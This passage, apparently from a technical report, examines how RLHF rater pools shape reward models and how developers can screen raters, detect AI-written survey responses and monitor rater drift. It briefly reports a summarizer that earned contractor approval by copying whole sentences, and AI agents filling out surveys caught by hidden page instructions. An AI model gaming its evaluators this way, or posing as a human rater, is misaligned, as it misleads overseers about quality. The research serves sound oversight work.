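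To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using the same preference labels and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more labels reduced the gap, which largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models, trained with a method designed to preserve more of the base model, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

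This is strong evidence that two developers could buy the same labels from the same people and end up with models that have different values. It doesn't show that the base model matters more than the raters, because Christian and colleagues never varied the raters. In their results, training on 100,000 comparisons nearly closed the gap between Gemma and Llama, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. But they measured that gap with one-word answers, which are an unusual test, and other values may need more data.

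*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for possible answers with the responses of Americans in opinion surveys and of the international participants in PRISM. Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. For the PRISM participants, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the American surveys, though, the order of demographic groups from most to least agreement tended to be the same across models. The models agreed most with people from the South and people with less formal education.

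The shared order could come from similar pretraining data, similar preference data or the method. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would still match some groups better than others, because it would come closest to the groups whose opinions are most evenly spread. The seven models also differed in base model, size and preference data, so the wide range in agreement can't be attributed to the base model alone.

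The dispute matters less than it seems for someone monitoring a rater pool, because if a developer trains twice from the same base, the base can't explain a difference between the results, however strong its influence. The problem arises when a company releases a model with both a new base and new raters, and outsiders try to work out which of them changed its behavior.

### Guessing the raters from the model

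Several well-known claims about raters rest on such guesses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer with the responses of 60 groups of Americans. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained further on human feedback were closer to liberals, people with high incomes and the well educated. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this matched what was known about the InstructGPT labelers.

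The match is only partial. The labelers who answered OpenAI's survey were highly educated, but the published results don't include their politics or income. Most were not American, so it is unclear where they would fall on an American political scale. OpenAI's instructions to labelers, its researchers' example answers and its choice of prompts could also have moved the model in the same direction.

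The study found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, when asked about Joe Biden, put more than 99% of its probability on approval, although no large group of Americans is that unanimous. This result fits the magnification formula. With a coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a pool in which 64% of labels favored the approving answer would produce 99.7%. An extreme answer from a model is therefore poor evidence of an extreme pool. The model may also have generalized from other topics, without any rater ever seeing a question about Biden.

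*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) shows that a model's resemblance to a demographic group can be misleading evidence of who labeled its training data. It compares models' judgments in content moderation with those of human annotators. On three datasets, the models least resembled men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most resembled women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth, the closest groups varied by model. Yet no published survey of raters describes a workforce in which Australian and New Zealand women label much of the data.

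The most popular claim of this kind concerns the word "delve", which became far more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Hern suggested in the Guardian article *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024) that the word came from African raters, since it is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

The theory has a plausible mechanism. Labelers' vocabulary could enter the model directly, through the example answers they wrote, or through preference labels, where raters might not notice the effect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains "delve", and raters choose the version with the word 55% of the time, all else being equal. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would use the word about seven times as often.

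But the theory depends on two separate claims, that feedback made "delve" more common and that African raters were responsible. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) identified 21 overused words and found no evidence that the models' architecture or training text explained the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback. In an exploratory online experiment, however, people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, which complicates a theory based on that word. A follow-up by Juzek and Ward, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), imitated the feedback process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text containing certain overused words.

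That supports the first fact but not the second. To blame African raters, one would have to show that they favor "delve" more than other raters do when judging the same texts, and that they supplied enough of the labels or example answers to matter. Only one InstructGPT labeler is known to have been from Africa, but the survey was incomplete and concerned an earlier model than ChatGPT, so it doesn't refute the theory. The claim remains a guess, and OpenAI has not published the makeup of the workforce.

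### An experiment that would isolate the pool

A company that trains the most capable models could replace these guesses with an experiment. It would start with many comparisons that raters from both groups had labeled under the same instructions in the same weeks. From those labels it could build several training sets, for instance with 20%, 50% and 80% of labels from group A. Each set should have the same comparisons, number of labels and effective number of raters. Otherwise, differences between models trained on them could come from the amount of data or from a few prolific raters.

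The developer would then train a model on each set, using the same starting point and settings, and repeat this several times. Each repetition needs a new random seed and a fresh sample of raters from each group. Each also needs a control: two models trained on sets with the same composition but different raters. If the 80% and 20% models differ no more than the two control models do, the developer has no evidence that composition mattered.

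The formula for planning a test of raters also gives the approximate number of training runs, if V now stands for the variance between repeated runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, V is 4. Detecting a difference of 5 points, about the largest that Ali and colleagues found, would then take about 3 runs per composition, or somewhat more because the formula gives underestimates for such small numbers. Detecting the 1.5 points that might follow from a move to 80/20 would take about 28. It therefore makes sense to start by comparing pools drawn entirely from A and entirely from B, using a small model, and to test realistic mixtures only if the extremes differ. Training reward models takes even less compute, and would show whether the difference carries beyond the labels at all.

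Both groups of raters should judge the finished models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. An AI judge can rate more answers, but by its own standard. The test prompts should include ordinary requests as well as the political, religious and moral questions most likely to divide the groups, and the developer should report the results for each kind separately. To test whether the base model matters more than the raters, the developer would repeat the whole experiment with a second base model and compare the effect of changing the base model with the effect of changing the raters.

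The developer should measure the difference between groups in the labels, in the reward scores, in the answers right after preference training, and in the answers of the model it plans to release. Later training on a written policy or with AI judges may erase a difference that appeared earlier. If it does, the developer should repeat the check whenever it changes that later training, because the new version may not erase the difference.

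## Screening raters and checking that people did the work

Developers turn away some applicants, dismiss some raters and delete some finished work, because careless labels make a reward model worse. Each of these steps also changes the pool's composition unless it removes the same share of labels from every group, and developers can't assume that it does.

### How common filters select people

The easiest filter to apply is a rater's reputation on the platform. Mechanical Turk customers often admitted only workers whose earlier customers had approved at least 98% or 99% of their work. This was hardest on newcomers, because two rejections lowered the approval rate to 98% for a worker with 100 finished tasks but only to 99.98% for one with 10,000. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed American workers on the platform, and 56% called Amazon's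 "Masters" qualification an unreasonable requirement. Workers said that Amazon had stopped awarding it in 2019, so customers who required it shut out everyone who had joined later. Requiring a minimum time per task did little good, because workers reported spending the extra minutes on something else.

Attention checks tell the rater to pick a particular answer, which catches people who aren't reading. Test questions look like ordinary tasks, but the developer already knows the answer. These questions are fair only if careful raters from every group would give that answer. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) gave each annotator two attention checks and two hidden test posts, using only test posts that annotators from all the countries in the study had labeled the same way.

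The same researchers kept only people who passed all four checks. If a careful person has a 95% chance of passing each one, 19% of careful people will fail at least one. If people reading in a second language have a 90% chance of passing each one, 34% of them will fail at least one. Allowing one mistake would reduce both failure rates and the gap between them.

Repeated items show whether a rater gives the same answer twice, and they work better for clear-cut comparisons than for contested ones. Someone who gives the right answer 95% of the time will match their own earlier answer about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). In the running example, suppose each member of group A has a 70% chance of choosing X and each member of group B has a 40% chance. Members of A would then match their own earlier answers 58% of the time, and members of B 52%. Filtering on these matches is therefore more likely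 to remove people who are torn than people with firm opinions, even when none of them are careless.

### A cutoff on agreement with the researchers

Many researchers choose raters who agree with them or with other experts. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found that consistency with experts was among the main reasons researchers gave for choosing annotators for argument-quality datasets.

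To choose labelers for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues labeled a set of texts for sensitive content and measured how often applicants flagged the same ones. They also compared applicants' rankings of model outputs with their own. They looked for about 75% agreement on both tests, but the cutoff was soft and they made the final choice subjectively. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and sexual content, so careful people could easily have disagreed about some items. The standard was also fairly demanding, since the labelers they hired agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though on different comparisons.

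For example, an applicant pool might be half group A and half group B, with a cutoff that requires applicants to match the researchers on 30 of 40 test items. Everyone is equally careful and matches the researchers on 90% of the clear items. On contested items the researchers prefer X, so A's members match them 70% of the time and B's members 40%.

| Contested items out of 40 | A's members who pass | B's members who pass | A's share of those who pass | Their preference for X |
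|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% | over 99% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% | 56% | 57% |
| 20 | 85% | 8% | 91% | 67% |

With 20 contested items, the cutoff raises the preference for X by 12 points without removing any careless raters. Changing the pool from an even split to 80/20 raised it by only 9.

Such a cutoff suits a developer who wants labels that match its own preferences, as Ouyang and colleagues did. A developer using the same test to measure public opinion would have excluded most raters on one side. The published figures cover only the labelers who were hired, so outsiders can't tell whether the screening changed the demographic mix.

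### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A consistency filter seems to avoid this problem, because it compares raters with themselves instead of with the researchers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues examined consistency in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts.

They first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called the two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. In a wider count in their appendix, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls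 and 0 to a reworded version.

To test a filter, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. The researchers split raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

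That figure may be too high. According to the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half did. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the two counts together make about 19%, but removing the inconsistent raters alone flipped about 11%. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some borderline prompts, so a fair test would subtract that number.

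The filter also made the pool stricter. The consistent half rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the inconsistent half did, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the pool's average harm rating by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't random noise that cancels out. They did not test whether the filter improves a reward model.

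But the ratio can make a rater with good judgment look inconsistent. Suppose a self-harm theme contains three requests for methods and two questions from people trying to help a friend. A rater who gives all five prompts 90 has no variance within the theme and looks perfectly consistent, while a rater who gives the requests 90 and the questions 10 looks inconsistent, even though the prompts differ. The filter may therefore favor people who treat whole topics as dangerous, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. Showing raters the same prompt twice would be a better test, because a difference between the two scores couldn't come from the prompts.

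Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in this ratio. A developer who checked only whether the filter had changed the pool's demographics would probably have missed the change in harm ratings.

### Removing noise or removing people

Researchers can test whether filters catch careless raters only on a dataset in which someone has already identified those raters by other means. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use. One was DICES, including the 19 raters its creators had removed. The other was a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 40 of 207 responses were spam.

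Fleisig and colleagues tested three methods that score raters by how they label, including one based on average agreement with everyone else. On DICES, two of the methods did better than keeping every rater, but only when they removed a small share of raters, and accuracy peaked at 2–4% removed. On the worker survey, none of the methods did better than keeping everyone. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, they were often removing people who disagreed, and the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters.

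Agreement scores fail partly because they rely on careless people clicking at random. Most of the spammers labeled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Like the AI judge that always chose X, a spammer who always clicks the most common answer can score better on agreement than an honest rater.

The result comes from only two datasets, and the original researchers could have misclassified some raters as spammers. It is still a good reason not to use agreement as the main filter for subjective labels.

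*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that discounts spam but allows for groups that disagree, by estimating a separate answer for each group. In simulations, it recovered both groups' answers even though the minority had a quarter as much data. The model requires each rater's group to be known, and it performs poorly when an item has only a few minority raters.

### Raters who use AI

A rater can also pass a task to a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model in a summarizing task. People have more reason to use AI to write a summary than to pick the better of two answers, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to preference labels.

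In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. Because the Prolific group had only 50 people, the true share there could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

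Everyone on both platforms had an approval rate above 98%, so a good reputation did not guarantee that a person had written the answers. 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some people were working together or running several accounts. If so, there were fewer independent raters than accounts.

Outsiders know less about AI use among vendors' raters. When Zhang and colleagues collected preference labels through a vendor, they made 9.4% of the training tasks attention tests and asked raters to explain their choices. They removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. The grounds for removal included pasted explanations and suspected AI use, but also other kinds of poor work, so the total isn't an estimate of AI use. Some raters also use AI because they were told to. GlobalLogic managers, for example, told raters to consult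 Gemini.

### Software that answers by itself

An AI agent can now open and complete an online survey on its own. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. Most of the flagged responses showed poor comprehension and inconsistent answers, and looked like they came from older scripted bots.

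Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a trial in which a detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. Prolific built the detector and funded the trial. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that nobody outside the company can check the detector. The trial also used only five agents, so it can't show how many others the detector would miss.

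*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But people at home may be less attentive than people in front of a researcher, and some may have asked a chatbot for help, so not every failure can be counted as an agent. For a developer buying labels, the range between platforms is more useful than the average because it shows how much the choice of platform matters.

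Agents aren't hard to use, even though their prevalence has been low so far. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing but electricity, while the others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. No single check caught them all. Instructions hidden in the page always caught the five agents that worked through a free browser extension, but caught none of the four commercial ones. Two of those four always failed Google's reCAPTCHA test for bots, and the other two always pasted their text.

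These three checks together would have caught every run, but they would also catch some people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% of responses included at least one copy or paste. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may fail these checks less often.

### How AI use pulls labels toward existing models

When raters copy a chatbot's choices, the new model learns partly from an existing model's preferences. Suppose 20% of labels in the even pool come from people who ask the same chatbot, and it picks X 90% of the time. The share of labels favoring X rises from 55% to 62% (0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 90%), although nobody's opinion has changed.

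AI use also shrinks the measured differences between groups. If one fifth of each group copies the chatbot, A's preference becomes 74% and B's 50%, so the gap narrows from 30 points to 24. If half of each group copies it, the gap falls to 15 points, and a test needs about four times as many raters to detect it as it would for the 30-point gap.

The chatbot acts as one very prolific rater. If it produces 20% of the labels, the effective number of raters is at most 25, however many people are in the pool. An AI judge concentrates the labels in the same way, but when raters use a chatbot, the developer believes it is paying for human opinions.

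Xu and Malkin found signs of such a pull. Suspected AI users' written answers were more alike than other people's, and they answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about opinions and experience differently. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces. But 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 people were on Prolific. The differences could come from the platforms, or from people who used AI for the written answers and clicked at random on the rest.

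Filtering by agreement can favor people who copy the same chatbot, since their answers agree with one another. Conventional quality scores also do little to catch them. Retraction Watch reports that when Gordon's team gave its survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all the quality measures.

### Checks that still help

Records of copying and pasting were the most useful signal in Xu and Malkin's survey. Asking people directly whether they had used AI also helped, as long as they were told the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk 39% admitted using it, but nobody on Prolific did, so self-reports can't be the only check. Comprehension questions worked better than expected, given how easily chatbots answer them. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 91% of other people, perhaps because the suspected users clicked through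 the multiple-choice questions themselves instead of using a chatbot.

Neither speed nor the number of mouse clicks identified suspected AI users, who if anything took longer than everyone else. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use to about 28%, but 29% of responses were then useless, such as "yes" to an open question.

Written answers remain useful for distinguishing people from agents because they differed most between the two in Rilla and colleagues' experiment. A preference label is only a click, so developers need to ask raters to briefly explain some of their choices. Platforms can also verify identities, though this doesn't show whether the account holder made each choice. Prolific verifies IDs, checks for AI-written text and, since February 2026, checks for automated behavior, according to its chief executive, Phelim Bradley.

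Screening for AI use can also change the pool's composition. Some raters form their own opinion and use a chatbot only to polish the wording, and those writing in a second language probably do this more often. If the developer needs only the rater's choice, it should ask these raters how they used AI before deleting their labels.

### A screening procedure

The safest approach is to filter on effort and consistency, leave contested opinions out of the score, and measure how the filter changes the pool.

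1. **Build the test from clear items.** Try them on careful people from each group and drop any item that the groups answer differently. Repeat a few clear comparisons with the two outputs in reverse order, so that someone who always clicks on the left will fail.
2. **Look for low effort directly.** Useful signs are failed comprehension questions, long runs of the same answer, and pasted or irrelevant reasons. Tell raters in advance if the software records their typing.
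3. **Review people before removing them.** No single sign is conclusive, and a low agreement score should lead only to a closer look. If labeling patterns are the only evidence, remove no more than the lowest few percent. That limit doesn't apply when there is strong evidence of automation.
4. **Compare the pool before and after.** Calculate each group's failure rate and share of the labels, the effective number of raters, and the average label on the same items. Include contested items in this comparison, even though they don't count toward anyone's score.

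In the earlier test with ten contested items, this comparison would show that 25% of group B failed, compared with 3% of group A. If the developer rescored the test on its 30 clear items, the gap would disappear, showing that the test had measured opinion. If a gap remained on the clear items, the cause could be language, confusing instructions or carelessness. The developer could fix the instructions and replace careless raters with careful ones from the same group.

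The comparison depends on accurate demographic records. In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers, nearly half admitted lying on demographic questions. If a pool were split evenly between two groups and 20% of each group named the wrong one, a real 22-point difference in failure rates would look like about 13 points.

Developers should also keep the labels they reject and the reason for each rejection. Fleisig and colleagues wrote to researchers who had reported removing spam and found that the rejected responses had often been lost. Without those responses, nobody can later check whether a filter removed careless work or unpopular opinions.

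## Detecting a change in the rater pool

A developer that screens its raters carefully can still have a different pool six months later. To detect the change, it needs to record who supplies each batch of labels, have raters relabel a fixed set of comparisons, and keep some of the same raters from one period to the next. It also needs to chart the results against preset limits and look for the cause when a result crosses them. Organizations that score exams already do much of this, because an essay should get the same score regardless of the year it is graded.

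### Why held-out labels miss the change

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which they collect along with the training labels but don't train on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose paper on rater state bias first appeared in July 2026, point out that if the same raters produce both sets of labels, any bias they share is in both sets, and the reward model scores better on the test by reproducing it.

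In the running example, a reward model that scores X above Y agrees with 55% of held-out labels from the even pool. After the pool moves to 80% group A, the same reward model agrees with 64% of held-out labels from the new pool. A developer who tracked only this figure would think the reward model had improved. Agreement between raters also rises, from 50.5% to about 54%, so it is no better as a warning.

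*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this problem at OpenAI. The researchers trained a model to summarize text using labels from Scale AI's contractors, then had Scale's contractors judge the results. The contractors preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to summaries written by people 96% of the time, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that some contractors used copying as a quick test of accuracy, which was not the standard they had wanted to teach the model. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it.

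A useful test therefore needs a comparison from outside the current pool, such as labels from an earlier period.

### Record the composition of every batch

The developer can most easily start with the composition records it should already keep for each batch. It can add the share of labels from people who joined since the previous batch. These figures cover every label, so they have no sampling error, and the developer can use them to detect a change before anyone relabels anything.

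Many changes in composition won't matter. A 30-point rise in A's share moves the pooled preference by 9 points in the running example, but by only 1.5 if the groups differ by 5 points. The developer could investigate whenever the predicted effect exceeds 2 points on a topic it cares about.

The share of new raters needs its own threshold, even when the group shares are steady. Marketplaces lose workers gradually, but a vendor can replace much of its workforce at once, and the new raters may differ from the old ones in ways no survey recorded.

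### Relabel an anchor set

The prompts, outputs and instructions in an anchor set stay the same each time raters relabel it, so a newer model can't explain a change in the labels. Scorers for NAEP, a US government test of schoolchildren, do something similar when they rescore a set of answers from an earlier assessment.

Before the first round, the developer has to decide which answer in each comparison counts as X. It might be the more cautious answer in one set of comparisons and the more politically neutral one in another. If the developer assigned the label at random, a general shift toward cautious answers would raise the count for X on half the comparisons and lower it on the other half, so the total would not change.

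The set should also contain both clear and contested comparisons. Nearly everyone picks the same answer on a clear comparison, so disagreement there can show that raters have become careless or have misunderstood something, but not that their opinions have changed. A change in the pool's composition will appear in the contested comparisons.

Choosing anchors by their old labels can make an unchanged pool look as if it has changed. Suppose raters prefer X 70% of the time on every comparison, and the developer has one old label for each. To get a balanced set, the developer picks 100 comparisons labeled X and 100 labeled Y. Half of the old labels in this set favor X, but an unchanged pool will choose X about 70% of the time when it relabels them, so the preference for X will seem to have risen by about 20 points.

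Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem at the testing organization ETS. In their simulations, the usual paired test gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of answers at each old score, but worked properly when the sample matched the original distribution of scores. Their solution uses a second score that another rater gave each answer in the first period. For answers that originally scored a 2, for example, they compare the new scores with those second scores instead of with the 2. Methods based on this comparison raised false alarms 1–2% of the time, and the best detected 79% of real changes, averaged over many sample sizes and kinds of change.

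The easy way to avoid this distortion in preference labels is to choose comparisons without looking at their old labels, then collect new labels as the baseline. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that the same distortion can arise when a scoring engine rescores a selected sample of human work. A developer that checks a new AI judge against selected old labels needs to take the same precaution.

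### Keep some of the same raters

To tell whether a shift in the anchor results comes from new raters or from existing raters changing their minds, the developer needs some raters who label anchors in both periods. Suppose the preference for X on the anchors rises from 55% to 64%, and returning raters supply 40% of the new labels. If returning raters still choose X 55% of the time and newcomers choose it 70% of the time, the newcomers account for the whole rise (0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 70% = 64%). If both groups choose it 64% of the time, something has changed how everyone judges.

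Returning raters are an imperfect baseline. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that people who score successive rounds of a test often change how they score between rounds. The developer should therefore compare returning raters' labels with their own earlier ones and check whether many of these raters have shifted in the same direction. One person's changed answers are weak evidence of a wider shift, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters often contradict themselves on similar prompts.

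The developer should also start with more people than it needs. At the half-life estimated for Mechanical Turk, a panel of 40 would have about 23 members left after a year. Those who remain may be unusually satisfied with the work, so even if their ratings stay steady, the ratings of those who left might have changed. To keep panel members from remembering their answers, the developer can split the anchors into matched halves and alternate between them.

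### Chart the results

A control chart plots each round's result against limits on either side of a baseline. The limits are usually set three standard errors from the baseline (three-sigma limits), and a result would fall outside them by chance alone about once in 370 rounds.

Suppose the baseline preference for X is 55% and each round collects 400 labels from 400 independent raters:

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points

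limits = 55% ± 3 × 2.5 = about 47.5% and 62.5%

A result of 64% is above the upper limit and triggers an alarm.

Recruiting 400 people for every round is expensive, so a developer might ask 20 raters for 20 labels each. Labels from the same person tend to be similar, which widens the margin of error. With a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, a factor survey researchers call the design effect. The standard error rises to about 3.5 points and the upper limit to 65.4%, so a result of 64% no longer triggers an alarm.

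| Panel for 400 labels | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm if the true preference is 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 raters, 1 label each | 47.5% | 62.5% | 74% |
| 100 raters, 4 labels each | 47.0% | 63.0% | 65% |
| 20 raters, 20 labels each | 44.6% | 65.4% | 34% |

The middle panel is the best compromise because it needs a quarter as many people as the first and detects a shift almost as well. The last panel would miss a shift from a 50/50 pool to an 80/20 pool in two rounds out of three.

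The correlation may be higher than 0.05. If the developer drew its panel at random from two groups as far apart as A and B, group membership alone would produce a correlation of about 0.09, and the upper limit for 20 raters would be 67.3%. The developer can remove that part of the noise by setting a quota for each group in proportion to its share of the current pool.

The baseline has sampling error too. If it comes from a single earlier round of 400 independent labels, the upper limit should be about 65.6% instead of 62.5%. Averaging five early rounds lowers the limit to about 63.2%.

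NAEP's scorers have worked with much tighter limits. Scoring stopped whenever the average difference between two sets of scores exceeded 1.5 standard errors, according to *t statistics*, a page from the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the test. The center says this rule wrongly flags about 15% of acceptable differences when there are many scores to compare. An alarm usually led only to a discussion of some answers or more training.

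For the panel of 20 raters, setting the limits at 1.5 standard errors would put the upper one at 60.2% and detect a true preference of 64% in 87% of rounds instead of 34%. A developer could use both sets of limits. If a result crossed the inner limit, the developer would check the composition records and run a second round of anchors. If it also crossed the outer limit, the developer would keep the batch out of training until someone found the cause.

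A cumulative chart is better for detecting small but lasting changes. After each round, the developer subtracts the baseline and half a standard error from the result, then adds the difference to a running total that can't fall below zero. The chart flags a change when the total passes five standard errors. A second total tracks decreases in the same way. If the true preference moved from 55% to 60%, this chart would flag the change in the panel of 20 raters after about six rounds, compared with about 18 for the ordinary three-sigma chart.

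A chart of agreement between old and new labels is less useful, because agreement can barely change while preferences shift. In the running example, the preference for X rises by 9 points, but two raters from the even pool agree 50.5% of the time, and a rater from the even pool agrees with one from the 80/20 pool 51.4% of the time. That change would pass the NCES check, which sensibly allows for ordinary disagreement. NCES expects scorers to match an earlier year's scores almost as often as the earlier scorers matched one another, within 8% for short questions and 10% for those with more points.

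### Find the cause

When a chart shows a change, the first calculation is how much of it comes from the pool's composition. Suppose the anchor results by group are these:

| | A's share | B's share | A's preference for X | B's preference for X | Pooled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 50% | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Later period | 80% | 20% | 72% | 38% | 65.2% |

The pooled preference has risen by 10.2 points. Demographers split such changes with a method that Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, which averages each quantity over the two periods:

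composition = change in A's share × (A's average preference − B's average preference)

judgment = (A's average share × change in A's preference) + (B's average share × change in B's preference)

The composition part is 0.3 × (71% − 39%) = 9.6 points. The judgment part is 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × (−2) = 0.6 points. Without averaging, the split would depend on an arbitrary choice of which period's preferences to use. Composition would account for 9 points with the earlier preferences and all 10.2 with the later ones.

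The judgment figure is small even though the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 34. The developer should therefore check each group's change as well as the total. It should also be cautious about a 2-point change, since detecting one reliably would take more than 8,000 independent labels per group in each period.

Composition and judgment don't exhaust the possibilities, and the returning raters help to distinguish the rest.

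| Likely cause | Recorded group shares | Returning raters on the anchors | Newcomers, compared with returning raters from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition changed | changed | same as before | similar |
| Composition changed on an unrecorded trait | same as before | same as before | different |
| New instructions, a new screen or shared working conditions | same as before | changed | similar |
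| Only the models' outputs changed | same as before | same as before | similar |

In the last row, labels on the anchors stay the same while labels on new outputs change. Several causes can operate at once, so the developer needs to know the sizes of the changes as well as their pattern.

If returning raters' ratings have changed, the developer can test the instructions by giving half of the raters the old version and half the new one. It should also ask the raters what has changed, because they may know about a supervisor's new rule before the developer does. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that reversed the reward and trained a model to write sexually explicit text while the researchers were asleep. They discovered it after training had finished, and suggested letting any labeler halt a run, just as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

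### Tests for the effects of working conditions

If returning raters' preferences have changed but the instructions haven't, the raters' working conditions are a possible cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and put off giving advice. The effect on the pool is the share of labels from strained raters multiplied by the change in their preference. If 20% of labels come from raters whose preference has risen by 15 points, the pooled preference rises by 3 points.

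That is too little to trigger an alarm on a chart of 400 labels, but it could still affect the model. If the pooled preference rises from 50% to 53%, the reward gap rises by 0.12. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the ideal policy would then choose the validating answer 77% of the time, up from 50%.

The paper describes several checks on the labels. A developer can look for dates on which the labels change abruptly and compare them with changes to the rubric, the model version or the vendor's policies. It can also check whether labels change within a session as a rater sees more distressing prompts, and whether many raters' labels shift together. If the strain comes from other work, such as content moderation, the effect should instead depend on a rater's earlier assignments. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if the labels stay stable once the developer has accounted for topic, model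 version and instructions.

Other tests look for traces in a finished model. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, on loneliness, on neutral subjects, and on borderline cases such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. The auditor samples at least five answers per prompt and measures, for example, how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers for each suggestion of help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

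- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- The pattern in models' answers is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral ones.
- Models trained with different rater populations differ most on trauma prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical help when a user is distressed.
- On borderline prompts, affected models give support more often and refuse less often.

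The version of the paper dated September 30, 2026 reports no results from any of these tests. Outsiders can't run the first one because it needs records of what each rater saw and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to check whether their measures are reliable and detect differences between prompts and training stages. The pilot can't show that strained raters caused those differences, partly because OpenAI's GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training.

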